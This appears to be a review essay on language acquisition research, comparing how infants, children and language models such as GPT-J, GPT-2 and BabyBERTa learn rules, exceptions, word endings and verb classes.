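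Infants who had heard 11 rule examples and 5 exceptions looked at the screen 2.3 seconds longer per trial when they heard the unfamiliar swap, which suggests they noticed the change. Infants who had heard 10 rule examples and 6 exceptions looked only half a second longer, a difference that could easily be chance. The limit for 16 items is 5.8 exceptions, so the sixth exception seems to have kept infants from learning the rule.

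The evidence for this is thin. The difference between the two groups was significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.04), and the data were only about twice as likely if there was a real difference as if there was none. Shi and Emond also combined these results with earlier experiments in which 50% to 100% of the examples followed the rule. A sudden step at the limit explained 6.8% of the variation in looking times and a gradual trend explained 3.2%, so the step fits better but neither explains much. Shi and Emond add that their experiment cannot distinguish an abstract rule from an analogy.

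Children's recorded speech fits the principle less well. Ma and colleagues studied recordings of eight children up to each child's first error with "-ed," such as Eve's "I seed it." A child who makes this error must already have the rule, so she should know few enough irregular verbs to stay within the limit. Only Peter did. He had used 424 verbs, 67 of them irregular, and his limit was 70. Eve had used 93, 36 of them irregular, and her limit was about 21. However, irregular verbs tend to be very common, so a short recording will catch a larger share of the irregular verbs a child knows than of the regular ones. The principle also failed to match what learners did in an experiment with invented suffixes, reported in *Linguistic Rule Generalisation Creates the Same Distributional Structure That Feeds It* (2025).

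### A small language model shows no sudden limit

In *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning*, Friedman, Harnad and Shi (2026) gave a version of the infants' task to BabyBERTa, a language model designed to learn from about as much language as a child might hear. They made up 10,000 words from random letters, such as "Qih" and "gLkh." Each training sentence had three of these words followed by the same three in a different order. Sentences that followed the rule had the order ABC-BAC, and exceptions had the order ABC-ACB.

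They trained many copies of the model from scratch, varying the number of sentences and the share of exceptions. Then they tested each copy on pairs of sentences made from words absent from its training sentences. One sentence in each pair followed the rule, and the other had the order ABC-CAB, which never appeared in training. A copy passed if it gave the rule-following sentence the higher probability.

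When the models went through their training sentences four times, they learned nothing from 4,000 sentences or fewer, even when there were no exceptions. With ten passes, they began to learn with 2,000 sentences, and 4,000 sentences worked about as well as 10,000 had with four passes. Repetition therefore mattered a great deal for these models, although under the Tolerance Principle only type frequency (here, the number of different sentences) should matter. Token frequency also affects how language models form new words.

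Accuracy fell gradually as the share of exceptions rose. Friedman and colleagues looked for a sudden drop at the limit of N / ln N exceptions in six sets of models and found no significant one. Many models did well with more exceptions than the limit allows. The results were similar for a much simpler rule, that a string of sixteen 0s and 1s should begin with 1, although the models could learn this rule from a few hundred examples.

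A network that learns by prediction can learn a pattern without a sharp limit on how many exceptions it tolerates. The comparison with infants is less informative than it looks, because a 14-month-old has heard a language for more than a year, while these models began with random weights and nonsense words. The exceptions were also unlike irregular verbs, because they all followed a second rule, ABC-ACB. A model could learn both patterns and still pass the test, since it only had to prefer ABC-BAC to an order it had never seen. Yang also suspects that people never apply the principle to more than a few hundred words, far fewer than the thousands of sentences in the main experiment.

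### Entrenchment and pre-emption

Usage-based theorists usually explain the retreat from errors without assuming a fixed limit. One explanation is entrenchment. The more often a child hears a verb in the patterns adults use, the stranger it sounds in any other pattern, so every "The baby laughed" counts a little against "Mom laughed the baby." Another is pre-emption, in which the evidence comes from a rival expression with nearly the same meaning. If Mom pulls a face and someone says "Mom made the baby laugh," the child can infer that people don't say "Mom laughed the baby." In the same way, "went" pre-empts "goed."

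If entrenchment is right, an error should sound worse with a common verb than with a rare one. As Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026) recount in *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*, Anna Theakston found in 2004 that children and adults judged sentences this way. But someone who hears "laugh" more often than "giggle" probably also hears "made her laugh" more often than "made her giggle," so pre-emption could produce the same judgments.

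This overlap has made entrenchment and pre-emption very hard to separate in children. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reviews the evidence. Ambridge and colleagues found support only for entrenchment in their 2015 work, and in 2018 they found both effects reliable but could rarely tell them apart. In 2025, Anna Samara and colleagues reported experiments that used artificial languages to control what children and adults heard. All five studies supported pre-emption, and three found no effect of entrenchment. These results are the best evidence so far that pre-emption has an effect beyond that of frequency alone.

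Researchers can also control a language model's training text. Leong and Linzen (2023), in *Language Models Can Learn Exceptions to Syntactic Rules*, studied verbs that resist the passive, such as "last" in "Five days was lasted by the vacation." The judgments of the language model GPT-2 closely matched people's, and verbs that were rarer in the passive than in the active tended to sound worse in the passive. But for some verbs, frequency could not explain how bad the passive sounded. In *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning* (2024), they changed how often verbs appeared as actives and passives in the training text, and the models' judgments changed as entrenchment predicts. The verb's meaning had a separate effect, in particular how strongly the action affects someone or something.

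### Does a rival expression teach a model what not to say?

Guo and colleagues argue that models learn from pre-emption. They measured how much lower a probability 14 language models gave to an odd sentence, such as "She donated the library the books," than to the usual "She donated the books to the library." The share of a verb's uses that took the usual form predicted this gap much better than the verb's total frequency. They then trained GPT-2 further on invented sentences. Tripling how often a verb appeared in its usual form widened the gap by 0.73 bits per word, while tripling how often it appeared in the odd form narrowed the gap by only 0.29.

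*Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (Wang, Shi and Misra, 2026) tested pre-emption more directly. The researchers trained small models from scratch on 26 million words of conversation between children and caregivers. They prepared two versions of the text for each of six verbs, including "laugh," "cry" and "sleep." The first version left out every sentence like "Mom made the baby laugh" that contained the verb. The second left out the same number of the verb's other uses. The verb was therefore equally frequent in both versions, but only the second contained the rival expression.

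If pre-emption adds anything to entrenchment, a model trained on text that includes "made the baby laugh" should assign "Tommy laughed Mary" a lower probability than a model trained without that phrase. For most of the verbs, the model trained with the rival phrase assigned the error a higher probability. Wang and colleagues think the models were learning from verbs like "boil," which people use both in "She boiled the water" and in "She got the water to boil." A learner who notices this may conclude that a verb used in one pattern is likely to be possible in the other, and so treat "made the baby laugh" as evidence that "Tommy laughed Mary" is acceptable.

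They found some support for this by recording the models' judgments during training. Just after a model had trained on a batch of text containing "made … laugh," its judgments of "Tommy made Mary laugh" and "Tommy laughed Mary" usually moved in the same direction. But each batch held about 8,000 words, and the two test sentences share most of their words, so something else in the batch could have moved both judgments.

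The result changed when Wang and colleagues removed all 7,452 uses of the rival expression, for every verb at once. Models trained with these uses assigned the errors somewhat lower probability than models trained without them. The effect was weak, but it suggests that a model's avoidance of "laughed Mary" may depend partly on expressions with other verbs, such as "made her cry" and "made him sneeze." Pre-emption theorists, by contrast, have usually assumed that children learn the restriction separately for each verb.

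These experiments are well designed, but some of the changes to the text were tiny. "Smile" occurred with the rival expression only 15 times. Wang and colleagues had also reduced all words to their basic forms, so that "laughed" became "laugh." When they repeated the experiment with normal spelling, the effects for "smile" and "sneeze" reversed.

Wang and colleagues disagree with Guo and colleagues mostly because the two groups measured different things. Guo and colleagues measured the gap in probability between the usual sentence and the odd one. If a model is trained on many more examples of "made me laugh", that wording becomes more probable and the gap widens, even if "laughed me" is as probable as before. Wang and colleagues measured only the probability of the odd sentence. When they applied Guo and colleagues' measure to their own models, three of the six verbs appeared to show pre-emption.

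The correlations that Guo and colleagues report have a similar weakness. They score the rival form by its share of the total for the two forms, so the score is high whenever the odd form is rare. A model that had learned only how rarely "donate" appears in the odd pattern would produce the same correlation. The results show that models have learned which form is usual, but not that exposure to the rival form led them to reject the odd one.

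### Stretching a word's meaning

Speakers also put words into patterns where they do not quite fit. The article "a" normally goes with things we can count, so a listener takes "a water" to mean a glass or bottle of water. Linguists call this coercion, because the construction forces a new interpretation on the word. Bonial and colleagues compared how well language models handle coercion and pre-emption.

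A coercion test with invented nouns had people and language models choose between two five-sentence passages. In one, four sentences described a "glempkit" as a container that someone rinsed, corked and lifted, and the fifth was "Then he sipped the glempkit." In the other, four sentences described a "tropmir" as a substance, and the fifth was "Then he chipped the tropmir." People chose the glempkit passage 94% of the time, Qwen3-32B 85% and GPT-5.4 75%, while several smaller models were close to chance. The better models seem to have inferred that a glempkit was a container and then extended the word to its contents. But they might simply have assigned a higher probability to "sipped" than to "chipped".

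Adjectives like "asleep" can be used to test pre-emption. English speakers say "the cat that was asleep" but not "the asleep cat," although "the sleeping cat" is fine. In a 2011 experiment by Jeremy Boyd and Adele Goldberg, people partly extended this restriction to invented adjectives. Bonial and colleagues gave models similar choices, such as between "the asneld cat" and "the cat that was asneld."

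| | Known adjectives like "asleep" before the noun | Other known adjectives | Invented adjectives like "asneld" | Other invented adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Boyd and Goldberg) | 20% | 78% | 62% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.5% | 95% | 75% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.5% | 97.5% | 80% | 85% |

Both models made much the same distinction as people with known adjectives, but with invented ones the distinction vanished or slightly reversed. The models could still sort the words into the two classes almost perfectly when asked. In a third experiment, most models failed to extend a restriction from verbs like "pull" to an invented verb with a similar meaning, but GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o-mini extended part of it. Bonial and colleagues do not count this as true pre-emption, because the meaning of such verbs may explain the restriction.

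Bonial and colleagues conclude that models "coerce, but do not preempt." They agree with Guo and colleagues and with Wang and colleagues that models avoid many familiar errors. Their conclusion seems to contradict Guo and colleagues, and perhaps also the weak general effect that Wang and colleagues found, because they tested whether that avoidance extends to a word the model has never encountered, even in the rival pattern. Kanishka Misra and Najoung Kim had more success with models that had already encountered a new verb in one of two competing patterns. It may also be easier for a model to extend patterns from other verbs to "laugh," which appeared in hundreds of its training sentences, than to extend the pattern for "asleep" to "asneld," where it has little more than the spelling to go on.

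Bonial and colleagues suggest that models struggle because predicting the next word gives them no direct signal about what speakers avoid. This is only partly right, because the probabilities of all possible next words must add up to one. When training makes "made" more probable after "Mom," it lowers the combined probability of all other words, including "laughed." But this reduction is spread across thousands of words. Pre-emption requires the learner to single out the one expression that would have meant the same thing, and to realise that the speaker had a reason to use it but didn't. A child watching Mom pull faces at the baby can see what the speaker is describing, whereas a model that learns only from text has to infer it. Wang and colleagues propose adding information about the scene to the training text to test whether pre-emption then appears.

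## How do language models form words they have never seen?

In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko showed children a drawing of a made-up creature and said, "This is a wug." Then she showed them two and waited for them to say "wugs." Researchers now give language models the same kind of test, and the models usually pass. Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues asked six models and 160 people for the plurals of invented nouns in Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish (*Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, 2025). BERT almost always failed. The other five models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek, were about as accurate as the people overall and more accurate in English.

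These results do not show how the models form plurals, because the researchers made their nouns by changing the first consonant of real ones, as in "bocket" and "rospital." A model could produce "bockets" with a rule for plurals or by analogy with "pockets." Some people and some models gave "sungi" as the plural of "sungus," presumably because of "fungi," but the researchers marked this as an error.

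### The choice between "-ity" and "-ness"

English has two common endings for turning an adjective into a noun, "-ity" as in "availability" and "-ness" as in "selfishness." Linguists call this affix rivalry. *GLeMM* (2026), a multilingual dataset for research on word formation, gives French as another example, where "-age," "-ment" and "-ion" compete to turn verbs into nouns.

Which ending an English adjective takes depends partly on how the adjective itself ends. Hofmann and his colleagues counted the nouns in the Pile, the collection of text that GPT-J was trained on:

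| Adjective ends in | Invented example | Different nouns in "-ity" | Different nouns in "-ness" |
|---|---|---|---|
| -able | tegornable | 11,081 | 1,034 |
| -ish | friquish | 0 | 1,502 |
| -ive | cormasive | 4,508 | 2,438 |
| -ous | momogorous | 1,372 | 2,450 |

Adjectives ending in "-ive" and "-ous" can help to distinguish learners who use rules from those who use analogy. An adjective in either class resembles some words that follow one pattern and some that follow another, so a learner who applies the most reliable rule may choose a different form from one who copies the most similar words. The "-able" and "-ish" classes are regular, so both learners would choose the same form.

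Hofmann and colleagues published the full study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. They chose GPT-J, which has six billion weights, because its training data, the Pile, is public, so they could train the rule-based Minimal Generalization Learner and the exemplar-based Generalized Context Model on nouns from the same text. They also used a program to invent 50 adjectives for each ending, and checked that neither the adjectives nor the nouns formed from them occurred in the Pile.

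Each cognitive model was trained in two ways. The type-based version counts each noun once, however common it is. The token-based version counts every occurrence, so "sensitivity" has far more influence than a noun that occurs only once. For GPT-J, whichever of the two possible nouns was more probable after a prompt was treated as its choice, using 12 prompts such as "Turn the given adjective into a noun."

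The next table shows how often each cognitive model made the same choice as GPT-J.

| Adjective ends in | Rules, types | Rules, tokens | Exemplars, types | Exemplars, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

The cognitive models tied on the regular classes because they always chose the usual ending. GPT-J was slightly less consistent. With one prompt it chose "turgeishity" and "prienishity," perhaps because letters earlier in the word also influenced it. On the variable classes, the cognitive models agreed with each other on only 54% of the adjectives, and the token-based exemplar model matched GPT-J most closely.

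The invented adjective "pepulative" shows how the models can differ. The rule model produced "pepulativity" because its most reliable applicable rule adds "-ity" after "-tive." The type-based exemplar model also produced "pepulativity," as 88 nouns from adjectives in "-lative" end in "-ity" and only 27 in "-ness." But one of the closest neighbours is "manipulative," and in the Pile "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times and "manipulativity" only 26. These two nouns cancel each other out when each counts once, as a type, but their token counts strongly favour "-ness." The token-based exemplar model and GPT-J both produced "pepulativeness."

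### Does GPT-J use a rule for regular words?

GPT-J might still use a rule for regular classes like "-ish" and analogy for the rest, as the dual-mechanism model proposes for the past tense. To test this, Hofmann and colleagues took 48,995 adjectives that GPT-J had encountered in training, with ten endings including "-less," "-al" and "-ic." On average, GPT-J chose the noun that was more common in the Pile 89.5% of the time, and it did so 84% of the time even for "-ive," where the ending predicts the noun poorly. GPT-J's weights must therefore hold a lot of information about individual nouns.

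They then looked at adjectives for which only one of the two nouns occurs in the Pile. They defined GPT-J's confidence as the log probability it gave to the noun that occurs minus the log probability it gave to the missing one. In traditional rule theories, a speaker remembers "selfish" and a rule for adding "-ness," so she doesn't need to remember "selfishness." How often she has heard "selfishness" should therefore not affect her confidence in it.

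GPT-J was more confident about nouns that occurred over 100 times than about those that occurred ten times or fewer, for all ten endings and all 12 prompts. The percentage increase in confidence was smaller for the more regular endings. Hofmann and colleagues attribute this to analogy. If every similar adjective takes "-ness," those examples strongly support even a rare noun, but if similar adjectives take different endings, the noun's own frequency matters more. They conclude that GPT-J did not use a rule for any of the ten endings.

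### People follow types and models follow tokens

To find out whether people follow types, as usage-based linguists would expect, Hofmann and colleagues asked 22 English speakers to choose nouns for the invented adjectives, with 11 people judging each one. They also tested GPT-4. For "-able" and "-ish," GPT-4 agreed with the majority of people almost every time. The variable classes were harder:

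| Model | Agreement with most people, "-ive" | Agreement with most people, "-ous" |
|---|---|---|
| Exemplars, types | 76% | 64% |
| Rules, types | 72% | 56% |
| Exemplars, tokens | 70% | 52% |
| Rules, tokens | 68% | 52% |
| GPT-J | 63.2% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4 | 44% | 40% |

The type-based exemplar model was closest to people, and both language models were further from people than any cognitive model was. GPT-4's choices fitted the token-based models better than the type-based ones. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that people generalise from the number of different words that follow a pattern, while the language models give too much weight to common words. They argue that GPT-4 is even less like people than GPT-J in this respect.

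The evidence that people follow types agrees with earlier research, but the ranking of the two language models is less secure. People hardly agreed with one another on these adjectives, scoring about 0.10 for "-ive" and 0.05 for "-ous" on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. All of them chose "rebelorousness," but a noun also counted as the right answer if it won by only six to five. GPT-4's choices matched the majority's for 22 of the 50 "-ive" adjectives and 20 of the 50 "-ous" ones, and someone tossing a coin would quite often do as badly. The researchers also had to prompt GPT-4 to choose a noun, because OpenAI did not provide the probabilities they had used for GPT-J.

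A second comparison used 2,835 rare English words. People rated words with recognisable parts, such as "precancellation", as more familiar than the others, but GPT-J gave them slightly lower probabilities. Hofmann and colleagues take this as further evidence that language models don't organise their vocabulary around types. However, a word's probability doesn't measure its familiarity, because a model trained to predict text ought to give a rare word a low probability even if the model has useful information about the word's parts.

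### How strong is the case for analogy?

For "-ive," the token-based exemplar model beat the token-based rule model by 2.6 percentage points, or about one adjective in 50. The difference was not statistically significant, so the "-ive" results do not show that GPT-J uses analogy rather than rules. The "-ous" results are better evidence, because there the exemplar model did significantly better than all three others. The direct comparison on invented words therefore depends mostly on 50 adjectives ending in "-ous." Even the best model failed to predict about 30% of GPT-J's choices in the variable classes, where guessing would have missed half.

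The results for GPT-4 are weaker still. The token-based exemplar model predicted 50% of GPT-4's choices for "-ive," no better than guessing. For "-ous," it predicted 80% and the token-based rule model 76%, a difference of two adjectives. These results suggest that GPT-4 relies on tokens, at least for "-ous," but provide little evidence about whether it uses rules.

The Minimal Generalization Learner was a reasonable model to compare against, since it had done well on the English past tense, but it represents only one kind of rule-based theory. A different learner might combine several rules instead of relying on the best one, or give more weight to common words in some other way.

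Some rule theorists would not expect a rule for the variable classes. Under Yang's Tolerance Principle, a rule for the roughly 6,900 nouns from "-ive" adjectives could have at most about 785 exceptions, but there are 2,438. For "-ous," the limit is about 460 and there are 1,372. For "-able," the limit is nearly 1,300, and the 1,034 exceptions, which are nouns in "-ness," fall within it. A learner who followed this principle would have rules for "-able" and "-ish" but not for "-ive" and "-ous." A smaller, more realistic vocabulary could give a similar result. Evidence of analogy in the variable classes does not count against a theory like this, so the argument against rules depends heavily on the frequency test.

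The frequency test rules out a system that never stores regular nouns. But a speaker could have a rule for "-ness" and also remember the nouns she hears most often. She would use the rule to form "friquishness," and she would be more confident about "selfishness" than about a noun she had rarely heard. We should expect something similar from any language model, because training makes a noun more probable each time it occurs in the training text.

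The smaller effect of frequency in regular classes does not settle the matter either, because Hofmann and colleagues measured it as a percentage. If memory added the same amount of confidence for every common noun, a system with rules and memory would show a smaller percentage effect wherever its rule already made it confident. Adding 1 raises a confidence of 2 by 50% but a confidence of 5 by only 20%.

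Such a system is possible, but GPT-J may not have one. For German plurals, adding a rule to a memory did not help. In *Where Defaults Don't Help*, Nakisa and Hahn tested simple models on German nouns that were not in their training data. The Generalized Context Model got 75.0% of the plurals right and a small neural network got 83.5%. Both did better than a model that combined a memory for similar words with a default rule. We can say only that analogy can explain much of GPT-J's behaviour, and that nothing in this study requires a rule.

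### Pieces of words

The cognitive models work with the sounds of whole words, but GPT-J often works with pieces of words, also called tokens (a different sense from the one in "token frequency"). Hofmann and colleagues combined the probabilities of a noun's pieces to get the probability of the noun. How a word is split could therefore affect which noun GPT-J appears to prefer.

Adding "-ness" leaves the adjective intact, as in "pepulativeness," while adding "-ity" changes its spelling, as in "pepulativity." Eight of the 12 prompts contained the adjective, and language models tend to repeat text they have just processed, so these prompts may have favoured "-ness." This bias cannot have had a large effect everywhere, because GPT-J usually chose "-ity" for adjectives in "-able," which also change their spelling. However, it could have changed the outcome of some close decisions for adjectives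 in "-ive" and "-ous." The cognitive models have no equivalent bias.

Dividing text into tokens can also hide relationships between words. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model in which "go" is token 564 and "goes" is token 4566. The numbers don't show that the two words are related, so the model has to learn the connection separately for each such pair, much as English speakers have to memorise "is" and "are."

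If this is part of the reason that language models differ from people, giving them information about what is inside each token might help. Edman and Fraser (2025), in *Mask and You Shall Receive*, tried this with small models. Along with the token "doing," for example, their model received the information that it contains "do" and "ing." They entered the model in the BabyLM Challenge, a contest for models trained on limited amounts of text. The contest had adopted the choice between "-ity" and "-ness" as one of a set of new tests, which *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (2025) describes as a measure of how humanlike the models are.

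The extra information raised the average score on this test from 34.3 to 43.7 with one training method and from 14.3 to 42.0 with another. It did not help with the past tenses of invented verbs. The scores also varied widely between similar models, and a model whose training had gone wrong beat all the others on the contest's combined score. The experiment suggests that tokens matter, but it doesn't show how much of the difference between GPT-J and people is due to them.

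Models can learn something about the sounds of words despite these obstacles. English speakers choose between "a" and "an" according to the sound that follows. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) added an invented token to three models, represented by a list of numbers similar to those for real words. Changing only the component related to sound strongly shifted the models' preference between "a" and "an." The token had never occurred in their training text, so the models could not have memorised its article. Their choice must have depended on a feature shared by many words, although a learner that works by analogy could also use such a feature to decide which words are similar.

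Other evidence suggests that models use smaller patterns within words less than people do. The letters of an invented word can suggest a meaning to people. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) compared people's and language models' judgments of such words and found that the models showed little sensitivity to these cues.

### Other languages and newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the full GPT-J comparison on a newer language model. The comparison requires access to the training text, which most companies keep private. It could be done with a few models whose training data is public, such as OLMo. Researchers have instead tested parts of the conclusion.

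One possible answer is that models depend on analogy. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026), people who learned a new verb without its meaning had no trouble extending it from active to passive sentences. The language models did this only when they could use an analogy based on meaning. This experiment concerns sentences, not word endings, but it fits the idea that models rely on similarity where people can use a general relationship between two forms.

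Hofmann and colleagues' broader claim that language models fail to form abstract representations of types looks too strong for current models. In tests by Bonial and colleagues, GPT-5.4, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V4-Flash used a short context to decide whether an invented verb described giving something to someone or moving along with it. All three classified all 40 verbs correctly. A model can evidently treat a new verb as a member of a class when asked to, even if it gives common words too much weight when choosing an ending.

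Researchers have also compared models with people using Spanish verbs. In the present tense, the verb "poner" ("to put") has the irregular stem "pong-" in "pongo" ("I put") and in all the subjunctive forms, such as "ponga," but "pon-" in the other forms. Neither sound nor meaning seems to explain why these forms share a stem. In *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans*, Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney (2026) trained five kinds of small transformer on Spanish verb forms and compared them with 107 Spanish speakers who had completed the forms of 15 invented verbs in an earlier experiment.

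Most of the transformers learned which forms of real verbs belong together, even when few verbs in their training data had the irregular pattern. With invented verbs, none behaved like the Spanish speakers, who produced the expected stem in 37% of "I" forms and 27% to 29% of subjunctive forms. Three of the transformers produced it in 79% to 88% of subjunctive forms but almost never in "I" forms, and the other two did about equally well on both. The invented verbs alternated between consonants in ways that no Spanish verb does, such as "bus-" and "but-," so the transformers may have failed because the alternations were unfamiliar rather than because they had missed the pattern.

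These transformers were trained on about the same number of examples of each verb, unlike in ordinary text, so common verbs had no more influence than rare ones. *Frequency matters* (2024), an earlier study by the same researchers, found under similar conditions that the number of verbs with the irregular pattern affected both what the models memorised and how they generalised. Transformers can therefore respond to type frequency. GPT-J's dependence on token frequency may come largely from its training text, in which some nouns occur thousands of times more often than others. Researchers could test this by removing most occurrences of the common nouns, retraining the model, and checking whether its choices for new adjectives become more like people's.

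How well models handle new words also depends on the language. Weissweiler, Hofmann and colleagues (2023), in *Counting the Bugs in ChatGPT's Wugs*, tested ChatGPT in English, German, Tamil and Turkish. It did best in German, which has eight ways of forming the plural, with no single one applying to most nouns. It did not match the best human participant in any of the four languages. *Evaluating Morphological Compositional Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) found that several models fell well short of people in Turkish and Finnish, where words can contain long series of endings.

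How accurately a model forms new words probably depends partly on how much text in that language it was trained on. Pantelidou and colleagues found that a language's number of speakers predicted the models' accuracy better than its grammatical complexity did. The models were significantly less accurate in Catalan than in Spanish, although the two languages are about equally complex by the researchers' measure. Spanish has about 60 times as many speakers, and presumably far more text online. The models seem to benefit from millions of pages of text, which a person who knows the Catalan plural doesn't need in order to apply it to a new noun.

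## Do language models learn single verbs first or whole classes first?

Hofmann and colleagues tested GPT-J after its training had finished. By then a model may have learned a lot about both single words and classes of words, and you can't tell from its answers which it learned first. Tomasello's account of child language predicts that knowledge of single verbs comes first, while early-abstraction accounts such as Fisher's predict that general patterns do. To find the order in a model, researchers give the same test to copies saved during training, called checkpoints.

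### Four classes of verb

Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, ran such a test on GPT-2 small, an early and fairly small transformer. They used 450 checkpoints from a training run of 400,000 steps, with 32 passages of web text per step. The test covered four classes of verb:

| Class | Examples | Number of verbs | What the next noun names |
|---|---|---|---|
| *To*-dative | give, sell | 35 | a recipient ("gave burritos to the ___") |
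| Motion | go, walk | 36 | a place ("goes to the ___") |
| Reciprocal | speak, meet | 16 | another participant ("speak with the ___") |
| *Spray-load* | spray, load | 16 | a substance ("sprayed the table with the ___") |

Jian and Manning collected several thousand real sentences with these verbs and cut each one off just before the noun. They recorded the probability the model gave every possible next word and averaged these probabilities for each verb. They compared datives only with motion verbs, and reciprocals only with *spray-load* verbs. The verbs in each comparison take the same preposition, so any difference had to come from the verbs.

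To measure how much two verbs' predictions differ, they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It is based on entropy (H), which is higher when the probabilities are more evenly spread:

divergence of P and Q = H(average of P and Q) − ½ × [H(P) + H(Q)]

The divergence is 0 if the two predictions are identical and about 0.69 if they have no words in common. For example, suppose only two nouns are possible:

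| Verb | "family" | "airport" |
|---|---|---|
| give | 80% | 20% |
| sell | 65% | 35% |
| go | 20% | 80% |

Averaging the probabilities for "give" and "go" results in 50% for each noun, a distribution with an entropy of 0.693. Each verb alone has an entropy of 0.500, so the divergence between the two is 0.193. The divergence between "give" and "sell" is only 0.014.

Early in training, the choice of verb hardly affects the model's predictions, so all the divergences are close to 0. If the model learns one verb at a time, its predictions for "give" and "sell" should soon diverge from each other. If it learns classes first, its predictions for those two verbs should stay similar while both diverge from its predictions for "go."

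Jian and Manning tracked learning about single verbs by the average divergence between verbs of the same class. They tracked learning about classes by counting the verbs that were significantly further from verbs of the other class than from verbs of their own.

Differences between the dative and motion verb classes appeared 50 steps before any differences within either class. For the other two classes, both kinds of difference appeared at the same time. The separation between classes peaked by step 3,000 for the dative and motion verbs and by step 1,000 for the other pair, while verbs of the same class kept diverging until the end of training. Two more training runs with different random starting weights showed the same pattern.

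Fifty steps is a very short lead in a training run of 400,000, and two of the four classes showed no lead. The result is better evidence against a long verb-by-verb stage than for a separate stage in which the model knows only classes.

Jian and Manning also followed four nouns, two typical recipients ("public" and "family") and two typical destinations ("airport" and "scene"). The probability of "family" rose and fell in much the same way after different dative verbs, and the pattern stayed similar for longer among these verbs than between verbs of different classes.

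### A comparison with simple counting

The training text itself might make classes easier to detect than single verbs for any learner. To check this, Jian and Manning built a baseline that only counts which words occur near each verb. It keeps a separate record for each verb, as an exemplar-based learner might. They gave it more and more of GPT-2's training text and calculated the same divergences.

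In the baseline, unlike in GPT-2, the dative verbs first moved apart from one another and then came together again as the counts grew. Only then were verbs from the two classes consistently further apart than verbs from the same class. Jian and Manning concluded that GPT-2's order of learning came from the model, not the text, and that the model has a bias towards forming abstractions. They do not suggest that these abstractions are innate, since GPT-2 has to learn every category from text.

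### The sequence of structures

A second experiment tested two patterns of sentence structure: whether a verb takes an object, as "astound" does and "fall" does not, and the relative clause. "The person thinks that they sold the land to" still needs a noun for the buyer, but "The person that they sold the land to" does not, because "the person" is the buyer. Again, as soon as the model began to distinguish the sentences in a pair, it did so similarly across the whole class of verbs.

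The structures emerged in the same order in all three training runs. GPT-2 began to distinguish verbs with and without objects before step 100, the four verb classes after step 100, and relative clauses around step 1,000 or later. Jian and Manning note that this fits theories in which children need simple abstractions before they can learn complex ones. They also grant that the order might only reflect how common each structure is in the training text.

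The model typically started to learn relative clauses at step 950 for reciprocal verbs and at step 1,900 for datives. A single rule for relative clauses should have applied to both classes at the same time. The model seems to have learned something closer to the partial generalisations that Lieven proposed for children, which cover more than one verb but not yet all. However, the dative sentences also contained an extra object and a different preposition, so the verb class may not be the only reason for the delay.

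### Memorisers that appear to learn classes first

Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, replied that the order of these two changes cannot show how a model learns. They simulated learners that store each verb separately and have no verb classes, so what a learner finds out about "sell" cannot affect what it predicts after "give." Yet under some conditions, such a learner appears to learn classes first.

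Their artificial language had two classes of 35 and 36 verbs and a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Each verb had 50 preferred words that tended to follow it. Some of these were common to all verbs, some only to the verb's own class, and most of the rest belonged to that verb alone. The main learner estimated probabilities with this formula:

probability of a word after a verb = (times the word has followed the verb + k) / (all words observed after the verb + k × 1,000)

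The formula treats every word as if it had already followed the verb k times, so each real observation changes the estimate less when k is larger. Suppose two verbs have each occurred once, followed by different words. If k is 0.001, each verb's observed word has a probability of about 50%, and the divergence between the verbs rises to 0.34. If k is 1, each observed word has a probability of 0.2%, and the divergence is less than 0.0002.

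Houghton and Kapatsinski ran the simulation 27,000 times with different values of k and different amounts of overlap between verbs:

| k | Class differences first | Single-verb differences first | Both at the same time | At least one not detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0% | 99.0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 98.9% | 0% | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 98.3% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 40.3% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 2.4% |
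| 1 | 70.3% | 17.0% | 9.9% | 2.8% |

The learner stores verbs separately in every row, and the rows differ only in how cautious it is. Another learner's estimates moved smoothly, with no random variation, from equal probabilities for every word to each verb's true probabilities. It appeared to learn classes first in 85% of runs.

### A relative test and an absolute one

This happens because the two changes are measured differently. The test for classes is relative. It is met whenever verbs of the other class are further away than verbs of the same class, even if all the distances are tiny. The test for single verbs is absolute, because the average divergence within a class has to reach a threshold, which Houghton and Kapatsinski set at 0.01.

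The toy example with "give," "sell" and "go" shows the effect. Imagine a learner that starts with 50% for each noun and has moved a tenth of the way towards the true figures. The divergence is now about 0.0018 between "give" and "go" and about 0.0001 between "give" and "sell." "Give" is already much closer to "sell" than to "go," so the learner seems to know the classes. But 0.0001 is far below 0.01, so it seems to know nothing about the difference between "give" and "sell," even though it has learned a tenth of that difference, just as it has learned a tenth of everything else.

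In their experiment on verb classes, Jian and Manning judged from graphs when each change began, without using a formal threshold. Houghton and Kapatsinski took the figure of 0.01 from the experiment on relative clauses. This matters little, because a rise to 0.0001 is just as hard to spot on a graph, and the simulations that Houghton and Kapatsinski repeated with other thresholds gave the same order. Houghton and Kapatsinski write that they could not check their thresholds against GPT-2 because its checkpoints are not public. But Jian and Manning say that the checkpoints are free to download, so someone could still run this check.

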